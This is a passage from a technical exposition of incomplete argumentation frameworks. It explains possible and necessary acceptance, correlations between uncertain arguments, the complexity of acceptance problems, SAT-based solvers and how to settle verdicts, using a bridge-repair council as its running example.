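The result is 0.19 when $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_f = 0.1$, and 0.99 when the two values are exchanged. The incomplete framework is the same in both cases, so $c$ is possibly but not necessarily accepted in both.

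Baumeister and colleagues describe how incomplete frameworks correspond to probabilistic ones. An argument is possibly accepted exactly when its probability of acceptance is above 0, and necessarily accepted exactly when that probability is 1. Discarding every probability strictly between 0 and 1 turns a probabilistic framework into an incomplete one. The reverse conversion requires inventing probabilities, and they warn that this suggests a precision that the available information may not justify. Computing the exact probability that an argument is accepted is also harder than deciding whether it is possibly or necessarily accepted.

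### Four questions about acceptance

A completion may have several extensions, so "accepted in a completion" can mean credulously or skeptically accepted there. Combining this with the choice between some and all completions gives four questions about an argument:

- Possible credulous acceptance: does some completion have an extension that contains it?
- Necessary credulous acceptance: does every completion have an extension that contains it?
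- Possible skeptical acceptance: is there a completion in which every extension contains it?
- Necessary skeptical acceptance: does every extension of every completion contain it?

Baumeister and colleagues consider possible and necessary acceptance only for arguments that are certain to be in the graph. An uncertain argument cannot be necessarily accepted, since some completions leave it out. One can test whether it is possibly accepted by treating it as certain.

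Their example has seven arguments, written here in capitals to distinguish them from those in the bridge example. $A$ attacks $B$, and $B$ and $C$ attack each other. $C$ attacks $E$, $E$ attacks $D$, and $D$ attacks both $C$ and $F$. $G$ attacks $E$ and itself. The arguments $A$ and $G$ are uncertain, and so is a further attack from $F$ to $D$. These three uncertain elements again give eight completions.

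| Left out of the completion | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $\{A, C, F\}$ | none |
| the attack from $F$ to $D$ | $\{A\}$ | none |
| $G$ | $\{A, C, F\}$ | $\{A, C, F\}$ |
| $G$ and the attack | $\{A\}$ | none |
| $A$ | $\{C, F\}$ and $\{B, F\}$ | none |
| $A$ and the attack | $\{B\}$ | none |
| $A$ and $G$ | $\{B, E, F\}$ and $\{C, F\}$ | $\{B, E, F\}$ and $\{C, F\}$ |
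| $A$, $G$ and the attack | $\{B, E, F\}$ | $\{B, E, F\}$ |

Under the preferred semantics, $D$ is not even possibly credulously accepted, because no extension in any row contains it. $B$ is possibly skeptically accepted, since it belongs to the only extension when $A$ and the attack are left out. But $B$ is not necessarily credulously accepted, because no extension contains it when $A$ is present.

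The opposite combination appears if someone learns that $A$ does not exist and that $F$ does attack $D$. Only the existence of $G$ is then in doubt, and two rows remain, one that leaves out only $A$ and one that leaves out both $A$ and $G$. $C$ belongs to one of the two extensions in each row, so it is necessarily credulously accepted but not even possibly skeptically accepted. $F$ belongs to all four extensions and passes every test, while $E$ belongs to just one and is only possibly credulously accepted.

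The grounded semantics gives each completion a single extension, so the four questions reduce to two. The same holds for the bridge dispute under all four semantics, because none of its completions contains a cycle.

A "no" to possible credulous acceptance and a "yes" to necessary skeptical acceptance are the most useful answers, because either one removes the need to resolve the uncertainty. Both become rarer as uncertainty grows. In their tests, Baumeister and colleagues used a parameter to control how much of each graph was uncertain. When they raised it from 0 to 0.2, the share of solved cases in which an argument was possibly credulously accepted under the admissible semantics rose from 35 to 71 per cent. The share in which an argument was necessarily skeptically accepted under the stable semantics fell from 56 to 21 per cent.

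Whether to check possible or necessary acceptance also depends on who resolves the uncertainty. Possible acceptance would be enough for the supporters of the repair if they could choose among all eight completions, but they would need necessary acceptance if their opponents could choose. More plausibly, the supporters decide whether to state $f$ and the opponents decide whether to state $e$. The supporters can then state $f$ to guarantee that $c$ is accepted, even though $c$ is not necessarily accepted in the original framework. Control argumentation frameworks, which Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis introduced in 2018, handle such cases by separating the elements an agent controls from those that are uncertain and outside its control.

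### Acceptance when no extension exists

Five completions in the stable column have no extension. In four of them, the cause is $G$, which attacks itself and has no other attacker. In the fifth, $A$ rules out $B$, which leaves $C$, $E$ and $D$ attacking one another in a cycle of three.

Every argument counts as skeptically accepted when no extension exists. $F$ is therefore necessarily skeptically accepted under the stable semantics, even though five of the eight completions have no stable extension. $D$ is not possibly credulously accepted, since no stable extension of any completion contains it, but it is possibly skeptically accepted because of those same five completions.

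The stricter version of skeptical acceptance that Dunne and Wooldridge proposed for ordinary frameworks fixes this, and Baumeister and colleagues extend it to incomplete frameworks. An argument is possibly accepted if some completion has at least one extension and every extension of that completion contains the argument. It is necessarily accepted if this holds for every completion. Under these definitions, $F$ is possibly but not necessarily accepted, and $D$ is neither.

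The problem arises more easily here than in an ordinary framework, since one uncertain argument is enough to cause it. Suppose the council adds an uncertain argument that attacks itself and is unrelated to the bridge. Half of the completions then have no stable extension, so every certain argument becomes possibly skeptically accepted in the usual sense. That includes $b_2$, which $d_2$ keeps out of every stable extension in all eight original completions.

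### Doubts that depend on one another

So far we have treated every combination of uncertain elements as possible, but in practice the uncertainties are often connected. For example, someone who knows about the photographs will probably mention them if a resident complains about the inspector. If $f$ is always present when $e$ is, the two completions with $e$ but without $f$ cannot occur. Since $c$ is accepted in all six that remain, it is now necessarily accepted, even though each of the three uncertain arguments is still uncertain.

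Merging can create combinations that nobody believes in. Suppose one council member has thought of both $e$ and $f$, another has thought of neither, and both accept $c$. In the merged framework $e$ and $f$ are uncertain, so one completion has $e$ without $f$, which matches neither member's view. Because that completion rejects $c$, $c$ is not necessarily accepted.

Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro (2021) added conditions, which they call correlations, to rule out such combinations. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, work with three kinds, where $X$ and $Y$ are non-empty sets of uncertain arguments:

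- $\mathrm{IMPLY}(X, Y)$: if all of $X$ is present, at least one member of $Y$ is present.
- $\mathrm{OR}(X)$: at least one member of $X$ is present.
- $\mathrm{NAND}(X)$: the members of $X$ are not all present together.

The connection between complaint and photographs is $\mathrm{IMPLY}(\{e\}, \{f\})$.

Enough of these conditions together can specify any set of completions of an incomplete framework whose uncertain elements are all arguments. The proof excludes unwanted completions one at a time. For example, adding $\mathrm{IMPLY}(\{e, g\}, \{f\})$ excludes only the completion with $e$ and $g$ but not $f$. An $\mathrm{OR}$ over all the uncertain arguments excludes the completion that contains none of them, and a $\mathrm{NAND}$ over them excludes the completion that contains them all. A parallel result by Fazzinga and colleagues covers uncertain attacks.

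Ignoring correlations between uncertain elements can only add completions. An argument that is necessarily accepted when these elements vary freely therefore remains so when some combinations are excluded, and one that is not possibly accepted remains not possibly accepted. The other two answers are unreliable. An argument may seem possibly accepted only because of a combination that cannot occur, and it may seem not to be necessarily accepted for the same reason, as $c$ does above. Baumeister and colleagues use similar reasoning for a framework whose attacks change over time. If every attack that ever changes is marked as uncertain, necessary skeptical acceptance guarantees skeptical acceptance at each moment.

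### A certain conflict with an uncertain direction

A conflict can be certain even when nobody knows which argument attacks which. The corrosion objection $b_1$ contradicts the inspection result $d_1$, but the council may not know which source is more reliable. The attack could run from $d_1$ to $b_1$, from $b_1$ to $d_1$, or both ways.

Mailly's rich incomplete frameworks add such conflicts to incomplete frameworks as a fifth component, taken from control frameworks. In a completion that contains both arguments, the first attacks the second, the second attacks the first, or each attacks the other. No plain incomplete framework has exactly these three completions. If either attack is certain, it appears in all of them. If one attack is uncertain and the other is left out of the framework, no completion contains the omitted attack. If both are uncertain, there is a fourth completion in which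 neither argument attacks the other.

In the unwanted fourth completion for the bridge, we accept both that the steel is too corroded to repair and that there is rust only on the railings. We never accept both in the three intended completions. Under the preferred semantics, the status of $c$ also differs among the intended completions. It is in if only $d_1$ attacks, out if only $b_1$ attacks, and in one of two preferred extensions if both attack.

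### Uncertain premises, rules and preferences

Correlations arise on their own once arguments have internal structure, because arguments can share premises. Suppose the council has asked for the full inspection report and doesn't know whether it still exists. If it does, it both records that the inspector stayed on the road and contains his photographs. The arguments $e$ and $f$ rest on the same uncertain premise, so they are either both present or both absent. In either case $c$ is accepted, so it is necessarily accepted. Marking $e$ and $f$ as separately uncertain would hide this.

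Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that plain incomplete frameworks cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Their counterexample has a premise $p$ that is certain, a premise $q$ that is uncertain, and a rule that leads from $q$ to $r$. In ASPIC+ a premise on its own counts as an argument, so one completion contains only $p$, and the other contains $p$, $q$ and the argument from $q$ to $r$. A plain framework would have to mark both $q$ and the argument from $q$ to $r$ as uncertain, so it would also have a completion that contains $q$ without that argument. An uncertain rule causes the same problem if other inferences build on its conclusion.

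Implications are enough to represent both uncertain premises and uncertain rules. If the arguments already present collectively use every uncertain premise that another argument needs, then that argument must be present too. For example, if a rule derives its conclusion from two uncertain premises $p$ and $q$ together, neither premise alone is enough, so the implication must have two arguments on its left side. A 2023 paper by the same two researchers had claimed that one argument was always enough, and the 2026 paper corrects this.

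Uncertain rules can represent more than uncertain premises can. Suppose one uncertain rule produces an argument $x$ without any premises, and two others extend $x$ to $y$ and to $z$. The completions are the empty one, $x$ alone, $x$ with $y$, $x$ with $z$, and all three. To get the same completions from uncertain premises, $y$ would need the premises of $x$ and one more that neither $x$ nor $z$ uses, but that extra premise would itself be a fourth argument.

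Neither premises nor rules can produce every pattern of correlation. For example, no set of implications can express that two uncertain arguments exclude each other, since the completion that contains everything satisfies every implication.

Uncertainty about preferences has a different effect. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, considers two arguments with contradictory conclusions whose relative strength is unknown. Equal and incomparable strength both lead to mutual attack, so there are three completions, the same three as when the direction of a conflict is uncertain. Rich frameworks therefore arise naturally from uncertain preferences, which plain frameworks cannot represent either.

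Attacks can also depend on one another because whatever defeats a subargument defeats the arguments built on it. If it is uncertain whether an attack on the reliability of the inspection report succeeds, it is also uncertain whether $d_1$ survives. The attack on the report's reliability and the resulting attack on $d_1$ succeed or fail together. Representing preferences therefore requires implications between attacks, as well as the condition that at least one of two opposite attacks is present. Yuste-Ginel conjectures that these two kinds of condition are always sufficient, but has not proved it.

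Plain frameworks with uncertain attacks can represent an argument that may or may not attack itself. Uncertain preferences cannot, because an argument that contradicts itself attacks itself whatever the preferences are, as no argument is strictly weaker than itself. By contrast, uncertain premises or rules can reproduce any plain framework in which only the arguments are uncertain, for instance by giving each uncertain argument its own premise.

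All these results compare sets of completions and do not depend on a semantics. They show that a plain framework may misdescribe what is uncertain. Two frameworks with different completions may still agree on whether a particular argument is accepted, so the effect of a misdescription on acceptance has to be checked separately.

### Extensions without completions

In *Extension-based Semantics*, Mailly defines extensions directly on the incomplete framework, without using completions. The approach generalizes an earlier one for partial frameworks and has an optimistic and a pessimistic version.

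- A set is weakly conflict-free if no certain attack connects two of its certain members. It weakly defends an argument if, for every certain argument that certainly attacks it, some certain member of the set certainly attacks that attacker.
- A set is strongly conflict-free if no attack, certain or uncertain, connects any two of its members. It strongly defends an argument if some certain member certainly attacks each of its attackers, counting uncertain attackers and uncertain attacks as real.

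A set is weakly admissible if it is weakly conflict-free and weakly defends its members, and strongly admissible if it meets the strong versions of both conditions. Preferred extensions are again the maximal admissible sets. Mailly also considers combining strong conflict-freeness with weak defence, but rejects this because a set might then defend an argument that it cannot add while staying strongly conflict-free. For example, if $b$ has no attackers and possibly attacks $a$, then $\{b\}$ weakly defends $a$, but $\{a, b\}$ is not strongly conflict-free.

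In the bridge dispute with $e$, $f$ and $g$ uncertain, the only weakly preferred extension is $\{c, d_1, d_2, e, f, g\}$. It includes the claim because $e$'s attack on $d_1$ does not count. But it also contains both $e$ and $d_1$, so it is hard to read as a position that anyone would hold. The only strongly preferred extension is $\{d_2, f, g\}$. It leaves out $d_1$ because the only argument that could defend $d_1$ against $e$ is $f$, which is itself uncertain. Without $d_1$, nothing defends $c$ against $b_1$, so $c$ is left out too.

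The main advantage of Mailly's definitions is computational. They require only one graph, whereas the number of completions can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain elements. Most acceptance problems under these definitions are no harder than in an ordinary framework.

Strong acceptance is a cautious substitute for necessary acceptance. If an argument is certain and belongs to a strongly admissible set, the set's certain members can answer every attacker that might appear, so the argument belongs to a preferred extension in every completion. The converse fails when different completions support an argument for different reasons. For example, suppose that $e$, $f$ and $g$ are absent and that a newer inspection may have taken place. If it did, its finding that the steel was sound attacks $b_1$, and it also attacks $d_1$ by superseding the older inspection. If it did not, $d_1$ still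 attacks $b_1$. Either way, the corrosion objection is out and $c$ is in, so $c$ is necessarily accepted. But no strongly admissible set contains $c$, because the newer inspection is uncertain and nothing defends the older one against it.

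## How hard possible and necessary acceptance are to compute

You can check the eight completions of the bridge dispute by hand, but thirty uncertain arguments would give more than a billion. Some acceptance questions have a much faster method than checking every completion, and others almost certainly don't. Whether a faster method exists depends on the semantics, on whether the question is about some completions or all of them, and on whether one argument attacks several others.

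### Complexity classes as "there is" and "for all"

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Grounded acceptance in an ordinary framework is in P, because one can apply the characteristic function repeatedly until the result stops changing.

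The class NP contains problems of the form "is there an $X$ that passes this test?", where $X$ is short and the test takes polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Testing one assignment is quick, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments. The class coNP contains problems of the form "does every $X$ pass this test?", such as whether a formula is false under every assignment.

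Alternating "there is" and "for all" gives the higher levels of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy:

- $\Sigma_2^p$: is there an $X$ such that every $Y$ passes the test?
- $\Pi_2^p$: does every $X$ have some $Y$ that passes the test?
- $\Sigma_3^p$: is there an $X$ such that every $Y$ has some $Z$ that passes the test?

These problems are like questions about short games. A $\Sigma_3^p$ problem, for example, is like asking whether a player has an opening move after which they can answer any reply with a winning move.

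A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Most researchers believe that none exists and that each level of the hierarchy is harder than the one below. The hardness results in this section depend on that belief.

### Completions add a quantifier

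An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in every completion. Baumeister and colleagues worked out how this affects the complexity of deciding acceptance under each semantics. For every entry below except P, the problem is complete for the class listed.

| Acceptance | Ordinary framework | Possible | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
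| grounded | P | NP | coNP |
| complete, skeptical | P | NP | coNP |
| complete, stable or preferred, credulous | NP | NP | $\Pi_2^p$ |
| stable, skeptical | coNP | $\Sigma_2^p$ | coNP |
| preferred, skeptical | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_3^p$ | $\Pi_2^p$ |

The grounded extension is unique and easy to compute, so deciding acceptance in a fully known graph doesn't require quantifying over extensions. All the difficulty of possible and necessary acceptance under grounded semantics comes from quantifying over completions.

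An argument is possibly credulously accepted if some completion has an extension containing it. Deciding this is no harder than deciding ordinary credulous acceptance, because a single search can look for the completion and the extension together. In the bridge dispute, the completion without $e$, $f$ or $g$ and the extension $\{c, d_1, d_2\}$ prove that $c$ is possibly accepted, and this pair can be checked quickly. Necessary credulous acceptance is harder because every completion must have such an extension, and "for every completion" cannot be merged with "there is an extension" into one search. Under the stable semantics, necessary skeptical acceptance is no harder than ordinary skeptical acceptance, since both the completions and the extensions are covered by "for every". Possible skeptical acceptance is harder because it combines "there is a completion" with "for every extension".

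The preferred semantics starts from a higher level because even recognizing a preferred extension is hard, since one has to rule out every larger admissible set. An argument is skeptically accepted if every admissible set without it lies inside some larger admissible set, which is a "for all" followed by a "there is". Necessary acceptance adds another "for all" at the front, which leaves the problem at $\Pi_2^p$. Possible acceptance adds a "there is" at the front, which raises it to the third level. Credulous acceptance doesn't require checking for larger sets. Every admissible set is part of a preferred extension, so it is enough to find an admissible set that contains the argument.

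The stricter version of skeptical acceptance also requires at least one stable extension to exist. This raises the complexity of necessary acceptance from coNP to $\Pi_2^p$, because every completion must then have an extension. Possible acceptance remains at $\Sigma_2^p$. According to Baumeister and colleagues, the classification also holds for frameworks that include conflicts of uncertain direction.

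*Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2022) added the semi-stable semantics, which selects the preferred extensions that leave a minimal set of arguments undecided. Under the preferred semantics, an argument is credulously accepted if any admissible set contains it. This shortcut fails under the semi-stable semantics because an admissible set need not be part of a semi-stable extension. Possible credulous acceptance therefore rises to $\Sigma_2^p$ and necessary credulous acceptance to $\Pi_3^p$, each one level above the preferred semantics. Skeptical acceptance is as hard as under the preferred semantics.

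They also studied whether a decision will be possible once the uncertainty is gone. In their example, a party planner doesn't know whether Erik will come. If he does, Bob stays away in every preferred extension, and if he doesn't, Bob comes in every one. The argument that Bob comes is therefore possibly but not necessarily accepted, but the planner knows that Erik's answer will settle it. Checking for this property is $\Pi_2^p$-complete under the stable and preferred semantics, but only coNP-complete if the graph has no cycle of odd length. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies the related question of whether a particular uncertain element still matters to the status of a set of arguments, and gives exact complexity classes for the common semantics except the grounded.

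### Uncertain arguments in a tree

These classes describe the worst case over all graphs. If the graph is a tree, possible and necessary acceptance are both easy to compute. The algorithm below is derived directly from the labelling rules, not taken from the papers above.

In a tree, the claim attacks nothing, every other argument attacks exactly one argument, and there are no cycles. The algorithm starts from the arguments without attackers and works towards the claim. For each argument $v$, it assumes that $v$ is present and applies two rules:

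- $v$ can be in if every certain attacker of $v$ can be out. Uncertain attackers make no difference, because a completion can omit them.
- $v$ can be out if at least one attacker of $v$, certain or uncertain, can be in.

An argument without attackers can therefore be in but not out. The claim is possibly accepted if it can be in, and necessarily accepted if it cannot be out. There are no undecided arguments to consider, because a graph without cycles has none. With $e$, $f$ and $g$ uncertain, the bridge dispute is a tree, and the rules give:

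| | $f$ | $g$ | $d_2$ | $e$ | $d_1$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can be in | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| can be out | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

So $c$ is possibly but not necessarily accepted, as the list of completions showed.

The rules work because the subtrees do not overlap. For $c$ to be in, $b_1$ and $b_2$ must both be out in the same completion. If $b_1$ is out in one completion and $b_2$ is out in another, we can combine the part below $b_1$ from the first with the part below $b_2$ from the second to get a completion where both are out. We can handle an uncertain attack like an uncertain attacker, since a completion can omit either.

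The algorithm looks at each attack a fixed number of times, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree. It reads the whole tree, so this bound does not show how much of a tree can be left unread.

Probabilities are just as easy to compute on a tree. If each argument $u$ exists independently with probability $p_u$, the probability $q(v)$ that $v$ is in, given that it exists, is a product over its attackers:

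$$q(v) = \prod_{u \text{ attacks } v} \bigl(1 - p_u\, q(u)\bigr)$$

For the bridge this gives $q(c) = 1 - p_e(1 - p_f)$, the same value as before.

### When one argument attacks two others

Suppose the council considers two objections to the repair: the town cannot afford it ($p$), and it would close the crossing for a whole summer ($q$). A supporter answers $q$ that workers could repair one lane at a time ($n$). The county may offer a grant on condition that the crossing closes completely ($x$). The grant would make the repair affordable but rule out working lane by lane, so $x$ attacks both $p$ and $n$.

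With the grant, $n$ is out and $q$ is in, so $c$ is out. Without the grant, $p$ is in, so $c$ is out. Thus $c$ is out in every completion, but the tree algorithm would classify it as possibly in, because $p$ can be out (with the grant) and $q$ can be out (without it). Replacing $x$ with two separate copies would turn the graph into a tree, but it would also create completions in which the county both offers the grant and doesn't.

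This kind of conflict is enough to express any satisfiability problem. Take a formula with three clauses:

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

1. For each variable, create an uncertain argument ($x$, $y$, $z$) and a certain argument for its negation ($\bar{x}$, $\bar{y}$, $\bar{z}$). Each uncertain argument attacks its own negation.
2. For each clause, create a certain argument that represents the objection that the clause is false. Every literal in a clause attacks that clause's argument, so $x$ and $y$ attack $k_1$, $\bar{x}$ and $z$ attack $k_2$, and $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{z}$ attack $k_3$.
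3. Create a root $r$ that $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ attack.

Each completion corresponds to the assignment that makes the present variables true and the absent ones false. If $x$ is absent, nothing attacks $\bar{x}$, so $\bar{x}$ is in. A clause argument is out exactly when at least one of its literals is in, and $r$ is in exactly when all the clause arguments are out. So $r$ is accepted in exactly those completions whose assignments satisfy the formula. In this example, two of the eight completions do, one with only $x$ and $z$ present and one with only $y$ present.

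This graph has no cycles, so all four semantics agree, and no path in it has more than three attacks. A fast algorithm for deciding possible acceptance on such graphs would also give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The grant example is the same construction for the formula $x \land \lnot x$, with $p$ and $q$ as the clause arguments and $n$ as $\bar{x}$.

Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe published this construction in 2018, in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, with one more argument, which $r$ attacks. That argument is accepted whenever the formula is false, so it is necessarily accepted exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Necessary acceptance is therefore coNP-hard. The version in the 2021 paper makes $x$ certain as well, has $\bar{x}$ attack $x$, and adds an uncertain argument that attacks $\bar{x}$. That graph also has no cycles.

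Both papers use cycles to reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They add variables whose two literals are certain and attack each other, so each stable extension contains exactly one of them. The completion then sets some of the variables and the extension sets the rest, which gives the two alternating quantifiers. On graphs without cycles, each completion has only one extension, so possible acceptance is in NP and necessary acceptance is in coNP.

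Restricting uncertainty to arguments without attackers doesn't make the problems easier, because Alfano and colleagues show how to rewrite any incomplete framework into that form. The rewriting makes each uncertain argument $b$ certain and adds a chain of attacks $b_u \rightarrow b_c \rightarrow b$, in which only $b_u$ is uncertain. If $b_u$ is absent, $b_c$ is in, so $b$ is out, which has the same effect on the other arguments as removing $b$. They also prove that computing the probability of acceptance is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, even on graphs without cycles. So the product formula for trees doesn't extend to graphs in which subtrees overlap.

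### Solving the hard cases with SAT solvers

Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be quick to solve in typical cases. SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment satisfying a formula, often finish far sooner than the number of possible assignments would suggest. Niskanen, Neugebauer and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, used a SAT solver to build the first practical algorithms for these problems, and Baumeister and colleagues extended them to more semantics.

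The translation uses variables for whether each argument is present, whether each attack is present, and whether each argument is in the extension. For example, a formula of the following form prevents an extension from containing both ends of an attack:

$$(\mathit{pres}_a \land \mathit{pres}_b \land \mathit{att}_{a,b}) \rightarrow \lnot(\mathit{ext}_a \land \mathit{ext}_b)$$

Similar formulas express defence and the other conditions of each semantics. For the grounded semantics, extra variables record each application of the characteristic function. Computing the grounded extension takes at most half as many applications as there are arguments, rounded up, and a chain of attacks takes exactly that many.

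Problems in NP and coNP then take a single run of the solver. To test possible credulous acceptance, one requires the claim to be in the extension. Any solution gives both a completion and an extension that contains the claim. To test necessary skeptical acceptance, one requires the claim to be outside the extension. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the claim is necessarily accepted.

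Harder problems need repeated runs, in a procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. For possible skeptical acceptance under the stable semantics, with at least one extension required, it works like this:

1. Propose a completion that has at least one stable extension containing the claim. If there is none, the answer is no.
2. Look for a stable extension of the same completion that leaves the claim out. If there is none, the answer is yes.
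3. Otherwise, exclude this completion, along with others in which the counterexample would still be a stable extension, and return to step 1.

In the seven-argument example of Baumeister and colleagues, $A$, $G$ and the attack from $F$ to $D$ are uncertain. To test $B$, the solver might first try leaving out $A$ and $G$, since $\{B, E, F\}$ is then stable. But $\{C, F\}$ is also stable and does not contain $B$. The only other completion with a stable extension containing $B$ also leaves out the attack from $F$ to $D$. Its only stable extension is $\{B, E, F\}$, so $B$ is in every stable extension and the answer is yes.

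The exclusion in step 3 matters most when there are many uncertain elements. A stable extension remains stable if the completion loses an argument outside the extension, or gains one that a member of the extension certainly attacks. Suppose the example also had 20 uncertain arguments, each of which $C$ certainly attacks. $\{C, F\}$ would remain a counterexample whichever of them were present, so one exclusion would remove more than a million completions. Fewer changes preserve an extension under the preferred semantics. In the cycle of Bert, Ernie and Elmo, for instance, the only preferred extension is empty, but removing Elmo's statement leaves Bert's without an attacker, so the empty set is no longer preferred.

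For their tests, Baumeister and colleagues took graphs from a 2017 solver competition and picked a random argument in each as the claim. They made arguments, attacks or both uncertain, with probabilities from 5 to 20 per cent. This produced 4,200 incomplete frameworks from each of two benchmark sets. They limited each run to 900 seconds. For comparison, they ran a program that goes through the completions one at a time and passes each to an ordinary argumentation solver.

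| Problem | Class | Timeouts, one completion at a time | Timeouts, new algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| grounded, necessary | coNP | 329 | 19 |
| preferred, possible credulous | NP | 2,631 | 121 |
| stable, necessary skeptical | coNP | 2,301 | 192 |
| preferred, necessary credulous | $\Pi_2^p$ | 985 | 409 |
| stable, possible skeptical with an extension required | $\Sigma_2^p$ | 3,049 | 603 |
| preferred, possible skeptical | $\Sigma_3^p$ | 3,001 | 822 |

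Even at the third level, the new algorithms solved about four fifths of the frameworks within the time limit. The random choice of uncertain elements restricts what one can infer about debates, where the unexplored part could be much larger than 20 per cent of the graph. The grounded problem took about ten seconds on average, but it may have been unusually easy, because only 6 to 8 per cent of the answers were yes, and a yes requires the solver to prove that no counterexample exists.

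More uncertainty generally did not slow down the problems in NP and coNP. Most were solved faster on average than on the original graphs, probably because extra completions give the solver more ways to find a solution. Uncertainty considerably slowed the problems at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, where the procedure may have to try and reject many completions. Excluding whole groups of completions at once partly offset this slowdown. Niskanen and colleagues tested this on possible skeptical acceptance with non-empty admissible sets, at the highest level of uncertainty in both arguments and attacks. Timeouts fell from 225 to 104 out of 350, and the average time for solved cases from 39.6 to 24.3 seconds.

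## When further arguments can no longer change the verdict, and which still could

To find out which of $e$, $f$ and $g$ exist, the council would have to question the inspector, look for his photographs and ask the contractor about steel prices, all of which takes time. The council can stop once no remaining answer could change the verdict on the repair. Until then, it should ask only questions whose answers could change that verdict.

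### Settled verdicts

A verdict on an argument is settled if it is the same in every completion. With $e$, $f$ and $g$ uncertain, the verdict on $c$ is not settled, because $c$ is in under six completions and out under two. Finding the photographs would make $f$ certain and settle $c$ as in, since $f$ would defeat the complaint $e$ if anyone made it.

Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, start from a framework of the arguments stated so far and a larger, finite one called the argumentation universe, which contains every argument that anyone could state and all the attacks among them. A future of the current framework keeps all its arguments and may add others from the universe. An argument's acceptance is settled if the argument is accepted in every future or in none.

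Treating the stated arguments as certain and the rest of the universe of arguments as uncertain gives an incomplete framework whose completions are exactly the possible futures of the debate. An argument's acceptance is therefore settled if and only if the argument is necessarily accepted (accepted in every completion) or not possibly accepted (accepted in none). This holds for credulous and skeptical acceptance under any extension-based semantics, so the SAT-based solvers for possible and necessary acceptance can also test whether a verdict is settled.

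Researchers call this property "stability". The term is unrelated to the stable semantics, and an argument can be stable in this sense under the grounded semantics even when the framework has no stable extension.

Mailly and Rossit illustrate the test with a negotiation over three offers. One agent prefers the first offer, then the second. Its opponent has raised three objections to the first offer. The agent could answer each objection if every argument in the universe became available, but two of the answers attack each other, so the three answers can never all succeed together. The first offer is therefore settled as not accepted. The answer to the third objection also attacks the second offer. If the agent looked only at the current exchange, it would give that answer and damage its second choice without saving its first. If it checks whether the verdict is settled, it can propose the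 second offer at once.

### Separating out from undecided

"Not accepted" covers both out and undecided. In the negotiation, further arguments can no longer get the first offer accepted, but they could still change its label. It is currently out under the grounded semantics, because nothing answers the objections to it. If all three answers were present, the two that attack each other would be undecided. The objections they attack would then be undecided too, and so would the first offer.

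Mailly and Rossit suggest tracking the three labels, and *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* does so. It calls an argument settled as in, out or undecided if it has that label in every completion. Being settled as in is the same as being necessarily accepted. An argument settled as out or as undecided is not possibly accepted, but an argument that is not possibly accepted may be settled as neither, as the first offer shows. An inquirer who tracks all three labels must therefore sometimes continue where one who tracks only acceptance could stop. This matters if the inquirer will treat a rejected claim differently from an undecided one, for instance by closing a case instead of leaving it open.

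When a completion has several extensions, each label has a credulous and a skeptical version. An argument can be credulously in, out and undecided at once if each of three extensions gives it a different label. Under stable semantics, no extension leaves an argument undecided, so an argument can be skeptically undecided only trivially, when no extension exists.

### Minimal ways of settling a verdict

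If a verdict is not settled, the inquirer needs to know which uncertainties still matter. A partial completion resolves some of the uncertain elements and leaves the others open. It settles a label for the claim if the claim has that label in every completion that remains, and it is minimal if reopening any resolved element would leave the label unsettled. Adding an element is relevant to a label if some minimal partial completion that settles the label resolves the element as present, and removing it is relevant if one resolves it as absent. In an inquiry, "adding" an element means finding out that it exists, and "removing" it means finding out that it does not.

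For the bridge, the minimal ways are:

| Label of $c$ | Minimal ways of settling it | Relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| in | remove $e$, or add $f$ | removing $e$, adding $f$ |
| out | add $e$ and remove $f$ | adding $e$, removing $f$ |

Either change in the first row is enough to accept the repair, but both changes in the second row are needed to reject it. The argument about steel prices, $g$, appears in neither row because it attacks only $b_2$, which $d_2$ defeats in every completion.

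A quicker test avoids listing all the minimal ways. Adding an element is relevant to a label if and only if some way of fixing all the other uncertain elements as present or absent gives the claim that label when the element is present but not when it is absent. When $e$ is present and $g$ is absent, $c$ is in with $f$ and out without it, so adding $f$ is relevant to "in". However, $g$ makes no difference to $c$ under any of the four ways to fix $e$ and $f$.

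To see why the test works, we can start from the completion with $e$ and $f$ but not $g$. Nothing is uncertain there, so $c$ is settled as in. We then make elements uncertain again, one at a time, as long as $c$ stays settled. We can do this for $g$ and then $e$, but not for $f$, because $c$ would be out if $e$ were present and $f$ absent. The result is a minimal way of settling $c$ as in, and it contains $f$.

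Adding and removing the same element can both be relevant to the same label. Take the dispute about the county's grant, $x$, which makes the repair affordable but rules out working one lane at a time. Let there be two more uncertain arguments: the town has savings ($s$), which attacks the objection about cost, and the town could run a ferry during the summer ($m$), which attacks the objection about closing the crossing. There are now three minimal ways of settling $c$ as in:

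- add the grant and the ferry
- remove the grant and add the savings
- add the savings and the ferry.

Learning whether the grant exists is a step towards acceptance, on the first route if it does and on the second if it does not. Neither finding settles the verdict alone, so a relevant finding may have no effect until another is made.

### What to investigate next

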